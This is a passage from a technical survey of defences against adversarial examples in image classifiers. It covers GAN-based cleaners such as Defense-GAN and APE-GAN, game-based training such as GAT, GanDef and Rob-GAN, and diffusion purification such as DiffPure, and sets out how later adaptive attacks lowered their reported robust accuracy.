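Samangouei and colleagues had several reasons to expect Defense-GAN to be safe. A well-trained generator with enough capacity can reproduce clean images almost exactly, so cleaning should reduce accuracy only slightly. The generator was not trained to produce adversarial changes, so the closest image it can generate should lack them. The method also requires no assumptions about the attack and works with any classifier.

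Their last reason is that a white-box attacker who wants the exact gradient has to work back through all 200 steps of the search, which they expected to be prohibitively hard. As evidence, they report that under a one-step attack, one network kept 98.8% accuracy when the search ran for 200 steps but only 94.7% when it ran for 25. However, a shorter search also reproduces clean images less well. With 25 steps, another of their networks classified only 92.7% of clean images correctly, so poor reconstruction may explain much of the drop in accuracy under attack.

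The table shows average accuracy on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The one-step attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. In the last row, the attacker could only query the target model, and built the attack on a substitute trained to copy the target's outputs.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, Defense-GAN | Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
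| One step | 15.2% | 97.8% | 82.0% |
| Random noise, then one step | 8.7% | 97.4% | 82.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.3% | 96.9% | 83.1% |
| One step, built on a substitute | 50.0% | 91.7% | 49.1% |

These results contain two of the standard warning signs. The first is that the substitute attack is much weaker than the white-box attacks on undefended networks but stronger than them against Defense-GAN. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the low Fashion-MNIST figures to the large budget, which makes the pictures hard even for people to recognize, but the white-box one-step attack had the same budget and left accuracy at 82.0%. The second is that accuracy stayed so high under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which had no fixed limit on the size of its changes.

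Two earlier defences, MagNet and APE-GAN, each clean an image with a single pass through a network, so an attacker can compute the gradient directly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" Are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that neither was effective on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Samangouei and colleagues thought Defense-GAN's search would make it more robust than MagNet, so the case for Defense-GAN depended heavily on the search being hard to differentiate.

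### Leaving the cleaning out of the gradient

BPDA, the method that broke random pruning, avoids differentiating the search. Write g for the cleaning step, so that the defended classifier is f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla f\big(g(x)\big)$$

where J_g, the matrix of g's derivatives, is the part that is missing or useless. But a cleaner should return nearly the same picture, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of a function that returns its input unchanged is the identity matrix. In its simplest form, BPDA puts the identity in place of J_g. Each step of the attack then runs as follows:

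1. Clean the current image with the real defence.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image.
3. Apply that gradient to the uncleaned image.

Suppose a cleaner rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, and the attacker wants one pixel to be brighter. The cleaner rounds 0.52 to 0.5, and a tiny change to the pixel doesn't alter that result, so the true gradient is zero and PGD stops. BPDA keeps raising the pixel, to 0.54 and then to 0.56, which the cleaner rounds to 0.6.

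The general form of BPDA replaces the step that can't be usefully differentiated with a similar smooth function, but only when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, an image-cleaning defence, when they also used the replacement to compute the output. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

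### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, cleaned images with a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value from the values before it, row by row. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of the whole image. Adversarial examples had much lower probabilities than clean images, so the defence looks for the most probable image close to the input:

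$$\max_{x^*}\;p(x^*)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

Solving this exactly would take far too long. PixelDefend instead goes through the image once, setting each colour value to the most probable one within 16 levels of the original.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, an ordinary network with PixelDefend kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack tested. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training on one-step attacks, and cleaning only suspicious images, raised this to 70%. The attacks tested used the classifier's weights but did not account for the cleaning.

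Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system by differentiating through the cleaning step. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged after about ten hours of computing for 100 images. They also argued that changes that make an image more probable have little to do with changes that make it misclassified, so an attacker would struggle to do both.

BPDA with the identity reduced the 46% to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier. They attacked the same method but not exactly the same system, because they used a newer version of PixelCNN for which a trained copy was available. The identity approximates PixelDefend well because PixelDefend's output can never be more than 16 levels from its input. Defense-GAN has no such limit and returns whatever the generator can produce, which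 probably helps explain why BPDA did less well against it.

### Two attacks on Defense-GAN

Athalye and colleagues first considered an ideal Defense-GAN that always finds the closest generated image. If the attacker submits an image that the generator itself can produce, the closest generated image is that same image. The ideal defence would therefore return it unchanged, and the attacker only needs a generated image that looks like x but gets the wrong label:

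$$\min_z\;\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell\big(G(z)\big)$$

This is the Carlini-Wagner attack, except that it searches over latent codes instead of pixels. The attacker has to differentiate through the generator only once per step, so the gradients do not vanish.

On MNIST, this search found an adversarial image every time, each in under a minute. The average distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended network. Both figures are ℓ2 distances divided by the image's 784 pixels, so the ordinary distances are about 2.1 and 1.45. A perfect Defense-GAN would therefore force attackers to make changes about 46% larger on average, but it would not stop attackers who are free to make changes that large.

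The real Defense-GAN resisted these images because its search for a matching image is imperfect. The search starts from random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it usually ends at a slightly different image, which the classifier may label correctly.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real procedure with BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55% with distortions of up to 0.0051, or an ordinary distance of 4.0. Of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients, this was the only one they broke just partly, and their 2018 conference slides listed it as an open challenge.

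Protection that comes from an imperfect search is likely to weaken as the search improves. In Samangouei and colleagues' own tests on MNIST, lengthening the search from 400 to 1,600 steps raised accuracy on clean images from 98.7% to 99.6% but lowered accuracy under a substitute attack from 93.3% to 90.8%. They explained that a long search starts to reproduce some of the attacker's changes.

### Allowing for the errors in the search

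Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, completed the break. They too searched through latent codes, but added random noise to the generated image as a stand-in for the errors in Defense-GAN's search:

$$\max_z\;\mathbb E_{\tau}\left[\mathcal L\left(f\Big(G(z)+\sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big),\,y\right)\right]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784}\le 0.0051$$

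Here τ is Gaussian noise, σ sets its length, y is the true label, and the loss is high when a wrong class leads by a wide margin. Averaging over 100 noise draws at each step (EOT) favours images that stay misclassified when the defence returns a near neighbour. The attack could also use the whole budget to move well past the decision boundary, whereas the earlier search looked for the smallest change that worked.

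Accuracy fell to 3% in the set-up used by Athalye and colleagues, which took 20,000 steps from each of 20 starting points. With the original 200 steps and ten starting points, the search varied more from run to run. Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%. Trying several attacks on a random defence gives the attacker some extra chances, but that probably explains little of the fall from the original 97%.

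### Training on pairs of generated images

Jalal and colleagues also used latent codes to train a more robust classifier. Their "overpowered" attack searches for any two latent codes whose images are close together but get very different outputs from the classifier. The search does not start from a real image.

Suppose a clean image and its attacked version are ε apart, and the cleaner moves each of them by at most η. By the triangle inequality, the two cleaned images are at most 2η + ε apart. If the classifier treats every pair of generated images within that distance alike, no attack of size ε can change its answer much, even if the search is poor. The defence would need to refuse any input it could not reproduce to within η.

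The proposed repair, called the robust manifold defence, puts this attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta\;\;\mu\max_{\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2\le r}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),f_\theta(G(z'))\big)\;+\;(1-\mu)\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The distance r depends on ε and η, and μ balances agreement on the pairs against accuracy on the training images. Latent codes contain far fewer numbers than images, which makes the inner search easier. The search can also find weaknesses far from any training image.

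For MNIST, Jalal and colleagues alternated five rounds of ordinary adversarial training with one update on 50 such pairs, and repeated this about ten times. In this version the generator only supplies training examples, as in the defences that use a GAN to train a classifier. The table gives accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and all three networks were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

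| ℓ2 budget | Adversarial training | TRADES | With generated pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 96.3% |
| 2.5 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 95.2% |

The second row gives another reason to doubt the first. A larger budget lowered the other networks' accuracy by 14 and 22 points but the new one's by only 1.1, although its training had not covered changes of that size. Going from 40 to 100 steps made almost no difference, but every attack in this comparison was PGD, so the 96.3% still needs to be tested with attacks that do not rely on the network's gradients.

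On photographs of faces, the classifier's task was to label each image male or female. It gave different labels to the two images in 57% of the valid pairs found by the search before training, and in 22% afterwards. These figures are for the classifier on generated images, not the whole defence. None of the pairs found before training fooled the whole defence, because the cleaning search again failed to reproduce them exactly.

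### Why it did not extend to CIFAR-10

Defense-GAN can only return images that its generator can make. Handwritten digits vary in a few simple ways, and a small GAN covers them well. CIFAR-10 photographs vary far more, so cleaning one may remove the object along with the attack. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reports that the objects in Defense-GAN's reconstructions were unrecognizable. Samangouei and colleagues had warned that a poorly trained GAN would lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and they published no CIFAR-10 results.

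In *Defense-VAE*, Li and Ji (2018) ran the Defense-GAN code on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 41.0% under white-box attacks. Under one-step attacks built on a substitute model, it was 16.3%, only slightly above the 12.2% for undefended networks. The one-step attacks had a budget of 0.3, about ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, so these figures are not comparable with results at 8/255.

Their own cleaner replaces the search with an encoder trained on pairs of attacked and clean images. It is about 50 times faster and reached 44.3% in the white-box test, or 50.4% after further training together with the classifier. But its performance depends on which attacks were included in its training. On Fashion-MNIST, leaving out the Carlini-Wagner attack cut one network's accuracy under that attack from 87.0% to 43.5%. Like MagNet, it cleans in a single pass, so an attacker could probably compute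 its gradients directly.

Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, found that Defense-GAN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 35% and 47% under five attacks, compared with 78% for the undefended classifier on clean images. They improved this to between 43% and 56% by also using the discriminator, so that the search favours generated images that look real:

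$$\min_z\;\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G(z)-x\|_2^2-\log D\big(G(z)\big)$$

Defense-GAN also did badly on MNIST in their tests, reaching only 12% accuracy under a basic iterative attack. Their MNIST GAN had trained for just 2,000 steps, and their cleaning search ran for 5,000 steps instead of 200, which may have let it reproduce more of the attack. On house numbers, cleaning generally worked better the longer the GAN had trained.

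A better generator would preserve the object in the picture, but it could also produce more images close to any given photograph, including adversarial ones. Diffusion models later replaced GANs for cleaning images and largely solved the problem of unrecognizable pictures, so tests of them focus more on whether the cleaning resists an attacker who knows about the defence.

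## Training classifiers in a generator-discriminator game

Defense-GAN uses its generator only when classifying an image. Other defences train two networks against each other, one to attack and the other to resist. Adversarial training also sets an attacker against a classifier, but the attacker is a search algorithm such as PGD, which looks for a new change to every image in every batch and keeps nothing from one image to the next. GAN-style defences replace this search with a trained network, or keep it and add more networks.

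### A generator as the attacker

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, trained a classifier F against a generator G. The generator never sees the image. Its input is Δ, the gradient of the true label's probability with respect to every colour value, and its output is a change to add to the image. The two networks have separate losses:

$$L_G=F\big(x+G(\Delta)\big)_y+c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2,\qquad L_F=\tfrac12\,J(x,y)+\tfrac12\,J\big(x+G(\Delta),\,y\big)$$

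Here F(·)_y is the probability of the true label y, and J is the ordinary classification loss. The generator's loss falls when the classifier becomes less sure of the right answer, but rises with the size of the change. One round of the game goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and compute Δ for each with the current classifier.
2. Run the generator on these gradients and add its outputs to the images.
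3. Adjust the generator's weights once to lower L_G.
4. Take another batch and alter it with the updated generator.
5. Adjust the classifier's weights once to lower L_F, using both the clean and the altered images.

Suppose c is 0.2 and the classifier gives a cat picture a 90% probability of "cat". A change with a squared length of 0.5 cuts that probability to 40%. The generator's loss is then 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.9 for no change. If the classifier's next update raises the altered picture's probability of "cat" to 70%, the loss rises to 0.8, and the generator has to learn a different change to lower it.

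The paper's best results are for clean images. On a deliberately small network, the method raised clean accuracy from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training with PGD usually lowers clean accuracy, so the generator's changes may have been mild enough to act mainly as extra variety in the training data.

The evidence on robustness is more limited, because Lee and colleagues tested only one-step gradient attacks, not iterative ones. They computed the attacks either on the defended network or on a separate one. Their classifier resisted these attacks better than a network trained on one-step attacks did.

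### Why a learned attacker tends to be weaker

For any generator that keeps its changes within the budget,

$$\mathbb E\big[L(x+G(\Delta),\,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The defender needs to reduce the right-hand side, but training against a generator reduces only the left-hand side. A low training loss can therefore mean either that the classifier has become robust or just that the generator no longer produces the changes that would fool it. PGD can also miss the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues restarted it many times, and their results suggest that it usually gets close on ordinary networks.

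The design of Lee and colleagues' generator gives three reasons to expect a wide gap:

- It gets one gradient per image. Two images with the same gradient receive the same change, even if the loss behaves differently a short distance away. PGD computes a new gradient after every step.
- The gradient of a probability shrinks almost to nothing as the probability nears 100%. For images that the classifier is very sure about, the generator has little to work with.
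- It has to keep up with a changing classifier. Lee and colleagues justified a single generator update per round by assuming that the classifier changes slowly, but they set the generator's learning rate a thousand times lower than the classifier's.

The generator beat one-step attacks of the same size against a fixed, undefended network when the changes were small, but one-step attacks are easier to beat than PGD.

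The main argument for learned attackers is that they may produce more varied adversarial examples. According to *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), the examples from multi-step gradient attacks tend to lack diversity, and a generative model might explore more of the space. Some later designs give the attacking network the image as input, with or without its gradient.

Speed is a weaker argument. Lee and colleagues' method took three to four times as long as one-step adversarial training, which takes at least twice as long as ordinary training. The method therefore takes at least six times as long as ordinary training, not far below the factor of nine that Bartoldson and colleagues give for a training step with ten rounds of PGD.

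Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, shows how much robustness a network can lose by training against a weak attack, although the attacker here was a search procedure rather than a second network. The encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.35 becomes three ones followed by seven zeros. This step has no useful gradient, so its inventors designed an iterative attack for it and trained the network on the results. The network scored 80% on CIFAR-10 under that same attack.

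Athalye and colleagues attacked the network with BPDA, using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and its accuracy fell to 30%. In their tests, a network with adversarial training but no encoding kept 47% accuracy. The network with the encoding had been trained to resist an attack that missed many adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same result in ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. The adversarially trained version was trained against an attack that used one random deletion pattern per step. It scored 50% under a similar attack, but only 32% when the attackers averaged across 40 patterns per step. The same network with plain adversarial training scores over 40%.

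### A cleaner trained by a game

*APE-GAN* (2017) uses the game to train a generator that cleans attacked images. The generator takes an attacked image as input instead of random numbers and outputs a version meant to look unaltered, while a discriminator learns to tell these outputs from real clean images.

The training data contained only one-step attacks, yet the developers claimed robustness against many others, including the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner tested the claim by treating the cleaner and the classifier as a single network and running their usual attack on it. They targeted a random wrong class for each image and succeeded on every one.

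| Dataset | Average ℓ2 change, no defence | Average ℓ2 change, APE-GAN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

On MNIST, APE-GAN's cleaner increased the distortion an attacker needed by only 6%. The increase on CIFAR-10 was larger, and the distortion needed there, 0.72, is above the usual budget of 0.5. APE-GAN, like dropout detection, might therefore keep some accuracy under a modern test.

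The cleaner could also increase the distortion. Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial examples were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before cleaning and 5.8 after. Cleaning also strengthened faint lines that the attack had drawn. The generator had learned to undo one kind of change, and other kinds could make its output differ even more from the original.

### One detector for each class

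Asymmetrical adversarial training, which Yin and colleagues introduced in *GAT* (2019), keeps PGD as the attacker. It trains one detector per class, and each has a job like a GAN discriminator's. The "dog" detector has to give a high score to real dogs and a low score to images of other things, even after PGD has altered them to look like dogs to the detector. For a training image x with label y, detector scores h and a function σ that turns scores into values between 0 and 1, training aims to

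$$\text{raise }\;\sigma\big(h_y(x)\big)\quad\text{and lower}\quad\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\sigma\big(h_i(x+\delta)\big)\;\text{ for every } i\ne y$$

There are two ways to use the detectors. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. In the generative version, the system picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

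Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold, and wrote that its developers "seemed to have done everything right". The method was simple and the developers' adaptive attack was well motivated, but the attack's loss function was flawed. Once the attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors, whether or not that detector was relevant.

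Suppose the threshold is 0 and the attack has made the classifier label a cat as "dog". The dog detector gives −3 and the deer detector −1. The attack targets the deer detector because its score is higher, and raises that score to 2. This improves the loss, but the attack fails because the defence uses only the dog detector, whose score is still negative, and rejects the image.

For each of the nine wrong classes, the new attack got the classifier to choose that class, then raised the score of that class's detector. It used 100 PGD steps per class and kept the best result. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

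| Version | Original attack | One wrong class at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The second version does worse than adversarial training with PGD, which doesn't need an option to reject inputs. Tramèr and colleagues suspect the training is at fault, because the "cat" detector learns from clean cats and attacked images of other things but never from attacked cats, so it doesn't learn to keep its score high when someone alters a cat. They suggest training every detector on attacks for every image. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the remaining accuracies of 11% and 37% are probably close to the true values.

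### GanDef, the Minimax defence and Rob-GAN

Neither Athalye and colleagues nor Tramèr and colleagues attacked three other GAN-style defences, and no independent re-test of them is well known. Their developers' claims are therefore neither confirmed nor refuted, though the original tests differ a lot in quality.

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), in *GanDef*, kept PGD as the source of attacks and added a discriminator that reads only the classifier's raw scores. The discriminator guesses from them whether the input was clean or attacked, and the classifier learns to label images correctly while making that guess difficult:

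$$\min_C\max_D\;\;\mathbb E\big[\text{loss of }C\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\text{loss of }D\big]$$

With γ at zero, this is ordinary adversarial training. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, the attack has left no trace in the scores. In practice the game was unstable on MNIST, and Liu and colleagues steadied it by applying the second term only to attacked images when updating the classifier. They tested it with one-step attacks, a basic iterative attack and PGD. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

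| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked images only | 82.1% | 48.3% |
| Clean and attacked images | 83.7% | 43.5% |
| GanDef | 84.1% | 45.6% |
| GanDef, discriminator also used as a detector | 64.0% | 73.6% |

GanDef trains on both clean and attacked images, so the second row is the fairest comparison. In that comparison, the discriminator adds about two points. Training on attacked images alone, without a discriminator (first row), gives more robustness than GanDef.

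The 73.6% is much less certain. Liu and colleagues describe no attack that targets the discriminator, though Carlini and Wagner's merged attack from 2017 would be an obvious choice. Training the combined version also undermines detection, because the classifier learns to hide from the discriminator exactly what the detector needs. If training fully succeeded, detection would fail. Liu and colleagues calculate that the combined version has the best overall accuracy once more than 41.7% of inputs are attacks. If an adaptive attack brought the last row down to GanDef's 45.6%, the combined version would be worse than plain adversarial training at any proportion of attacks.

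*Minimax Defense against Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Lindqvist and Izmailov, 2020) uses the discriminator as the classifier. The discriminator has two outputs per class, such as "real 3" and "fake 3". Each image first passes through the generator, and the defence then adds the discriminator's two probabilities for each class.

Lindqvist and Izmailov argue that training a network in a minimax game gives it weights that gradient descent could not reach, which should foil gradient-based attacks. However, an attacker needs only the gradients of the finished network, regardless of how it was trained. Both networks in the game also learn by gradient methods.

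The paper reports results for one-step attacks, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, but not for PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 73.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 76.6% under DeepFool. Neither attack limits how much it can change an image, so accuracy this high suggests that the attacks did not work properly.

The paired outputs may be part of the reason. An attack that treated them as 20 separate classes could wrongly count it as a success when "fake 3" scored higher than "real 3", and stop there, as happened when AutoAttack was run against DUCAT's dummy classes. Whatever the cause, the figures are weak evidence of robustness.

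Rob-GAN has a better case. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, noticed that adversarially trained networks are much more robust on their training images than on new ones. More training images should narrow the gap, and a generator can supply any number of them. In each round, the generator produces images of stated classes and PGD alters the real ones. The discriminator then learns to tell real from generated images and to name the class of the real ones. Afterwards, the part that names classes gets further training on attacked images of both kinds:

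$$\min_w\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\text{generator}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss on N real images. The second is the same loss on generated images, weighted by λ. So the generator supplies training data, and PGD still generates the attacks.

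*Rob-GAN* compares this with plain adversarial training of the same network on CIFAR-10, using PGD. The paper scales colour values from −1 to 1, so its budgets are half as large as the same numbers would be on a 0-to-1 scale. The table converts them to colour levels.

| Budget | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| About 2.5 levels | 69.2% | 70.4% |
| About 5 levels | 53.7% | 57.4% |
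| About 10 levels | 23.6% | 30.3% |

On 143 ImageNet classes, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy was 5 to 7 points above the baseline under attack and 12 points above it on clean images. The baseline's clean accuracy there was only 20%, which left a lot of room for improvement.

These tests used only the PGD attack, and Liu and Hsieh still list accuracy under attack as unfinished work in their public code, so anyone repeating the tests would have to write that part. But the finished classifier is an ordinary network with no randomness and no cleaning step, and PGD is a reasonable first test for such a network. The idea has also remained useful, as the record network by Bartoldson and colleagues also used synthetic images as extra material for adversarial training.

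## Cleaning images with diffusion models

Defense-GAN did badly on CIFAR-10 because its generator could not reproduce ordinary photographs. Diffusion models can, and they only have to repair a noisy copy of the input rather than generate a new image. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 in 2022, against perturbations of up to 8/255. In later tests its accuracy was about 46%, and 17% or less when an image counted as a failure if it failed at least once in ten tries.

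### Burying the attack in noise

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It needs an ordinary classifier and a diffusion model trained on clean images, and it retrains neither:

1. Choose a time t* between 0 and 1, which sets the amount of noise. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it was 0.1.
2. Shrink the colour values slightly and add Gaussian noise.
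3. Remove the noise with the diffusion model in about 100 small steps, each of which also adds a little fresh noise.
4. Classify the result.

In step 2, the attacked image x_a becomes

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. At t* = 0.1, with the usual settings, α is about 0.90. Relative to what remains of the image, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 43 colour levels, five times the eight levels that the attacker may change.

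DiffPure therefore uses two of the three ideas at once. The noise should mask the attack, and the generative model should repair the damage. Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But noise also hides the object in the picture, so the model may restore a different one. A second theorem bounds the distance between the clean and purified images by the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with t*. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that this bound is never smaller than the attacker's change, so the theorem does not prove that purification removes any of it.

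With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same design in the comparison had 65.24% robust accuracy. The attack was AutoAttack with 20 noise draws per step, on 512 test images. DiffPure also did well against attacks that ordinary adversarial training does not prepare a network for. Under StAdv, which bends an image slightly instead of recolouring it, a smaller network with DiffPure had 55.0% accuracy, while one adversarially trained at 8/255 had 4.8%.

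### A gradient through thousands of layers

Each denoising step runs a network with tens of layers, so 100 steps amount to a network with thousands of layers. Ordinary gradient computation stores the output of every layer, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB. The attacks are also slow. An attack with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step runs the denoiser 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 times per image, which is why most of these tests use a few hundred images instead of the full 10,000.

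To save memory, Nie and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing and instead solves a second equation that retraces the cleaning in reverse. The result would be exact with a perfect solver, but real solvers take finite steps, which introduce small errors that can spoil the gradient.

Lee and Kim computed gradients with a cruder method, which made the attack much stronger. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so they computed gradients through a shortened version of the cleaning and tested the resulting adversarial images on the full version. Under PGD, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened cleaning. The defence was the same in both tests, so the poor adjoint gradients had inflated its score by 27.5 points.

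*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) kept all the steps. It stores the image after each step, then recomputes one step at a time on the way back, so it never needs the whole chain in memory. A second loss pushes each partly denoised image away from the noisy image at the same timestep t. This gives the attack a signal from the middle of the chain, where the gradient of the classifier's loss may have faded. Li and colleagues saved memory in a similar way but attacked with plain PGD, using 200 steps and 20 draws.

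| Tested by | Attack at 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened cleaning | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack, all steps | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, all steps | – | 45.83% |

With about 500 images, chance can move a result by four points either way, so the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also doubled the draws and doubled the steps, and accuracy stayed between 45.6% and 46.2%. About 46% is therefore a fair figure for DiffPure with one try per image.

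Two standard attacks, AutoAttack and BPDA, were surprisingly weak against diffusion-based cleaning. In Lee and Kim's tests, AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60%, even with their better gradients, while PGD reduced it to 46.84%. BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, left accuracy at 81.45%. It treats the cleaner as the identity function when computing gradients, which is probably a poor approximation when the cleaner redraws so much of the fine detail.

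Lee and Kim also tested a variant called GDMP, which steers the denoising back towards the input to preserve the object. Steering raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to as much as 93.75%. Robust accuracy barely changed under BPDA, but under PGD with better gradients it fell from 38.44% to 24.06% with one similarity measure and to 6.88% with another. The input is the attacked image, so pulling the output towards it also restores the attack.

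### Ten tries instead of one

DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so an attacker who needs only one success, say to get past a login check, can keep submitting the same altered image. If it fools the defence on 15% of runs, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1-0.85^{10}\approx 0.80$$

A test with a single run would probably record that image as robust.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) counts an image as robust only if the defence labels it correctly on all ten runs. For 46.3% of images, its attack on DiffPure worked on some runs and failed on others. Testing with a single run overstated robustness to ten attempts by 17.9 percentage points.

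The ten-run rule also penalizes errors caused by the cleaning itself. Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.98% on an average run to 76.56% when all ten runs had to be correct. The lower figure is the appropriate baseline for scores under this rule.

DiffHammer also changes how EOT averages gradients over the noise draws. If different runs of the cleaner have different weak points, their gradients can cancel out, so DiffHammer estimates which runs share a weakness and gives those more weight. To save time, it backpropagates the combined gradient through only one representative run.

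### Correcting the gradients as well

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, put repeated purification together with more accurate gradients. They found several faults in earlier attack code:

- A common solver library rounds the time steps. Code that did not allow for this could call the denoiser at slightly different times when computing gradients than when cleaning the image.
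- Most code purified the noise draws one after another, which was slow, so testers used few draws and got noisy gradients. The new code runs up to 128 at once on CIFAR-10.
- Attacks on steered defences such as GDMP left out the part of the gradient that passes through the steering.
- The DiffHammer code used Lee and Kim's shortened cleaning, but incorrectly.

The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with WideResNet-70-16. The first column of figures comes from the DiffHammer paper, and Kassis and colleagues measured the other two on 256 images.

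| Attack | All ten runs right, earlier gradients | All ten right, corrected gradients | Majority right, corrected gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, through the whole defence | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

The standard attack was PGD in the first column and AutoAttack in the others, so that row reflects a change of attack as well as the change in gradients. But accuracy under DiffAttack and DiffHammer also fell by more than half, so most of the drop probably comes from the gradients. In the same tests, BPDA left 32.81% accuracy when an image counted as correct only if all ten runs were right. Two of the three earlier attacks had therefore done no better than BPDA, which ignores the cleaner's gradient.

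Better gradients made less difference when each image was purified once. In that setting, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% accuracy after only ten attack steps, which is no lower than the earlier results of about 46%. The drop from 48.05% to 17.19% comes largely from counting failures over ten runs.

They treat the differences between the three attacks as random variation and conclude that specialised attacks add nothing once the gradients are correct. The majority-vote column supports this, since 38.28% and 39.45% are only three images apart. But 10.16% and 17.19% are 18 images apart, which is a large gap to attribute to chance. Since an attacker may use whichever attack works best, 10.16% is the better estimate for ten tries. The evidence favours the standard attack more clearly on ImageNet and against GDMP. With GDMP and a majority vote, the standard attack reduced accuracy to 16.8%,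 while DiffHammer reduced it to 25.39%.

The last column of the table shows a different defence, which purifies the image ten times and returns the most common label. Voting helps a lot against images that fool the cleaner only occasionally. The image that succeeds on 15% of runs would win or tie a ten-run vote only about 1% of the time. An image that succeeds on 60% of runs would win 63% of the votes, so voting doesn't help against it. Kassis and colleagues propose voting as the proper way to run these defences. The method resembles randomized smoothing, but uses far fewer copies and provides no certificate.

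DiffPure's robust accuracy on ImageNet also fell under later attacks. With a WideResNet-50-2 network and a budget of 4/255, it was 44.39% in the original paper and 31.25% under DiffAttack. Kassis and colleagues measured 12.11% when all eight runs had to be correct and 29.69% with a majority vote over eight runs.

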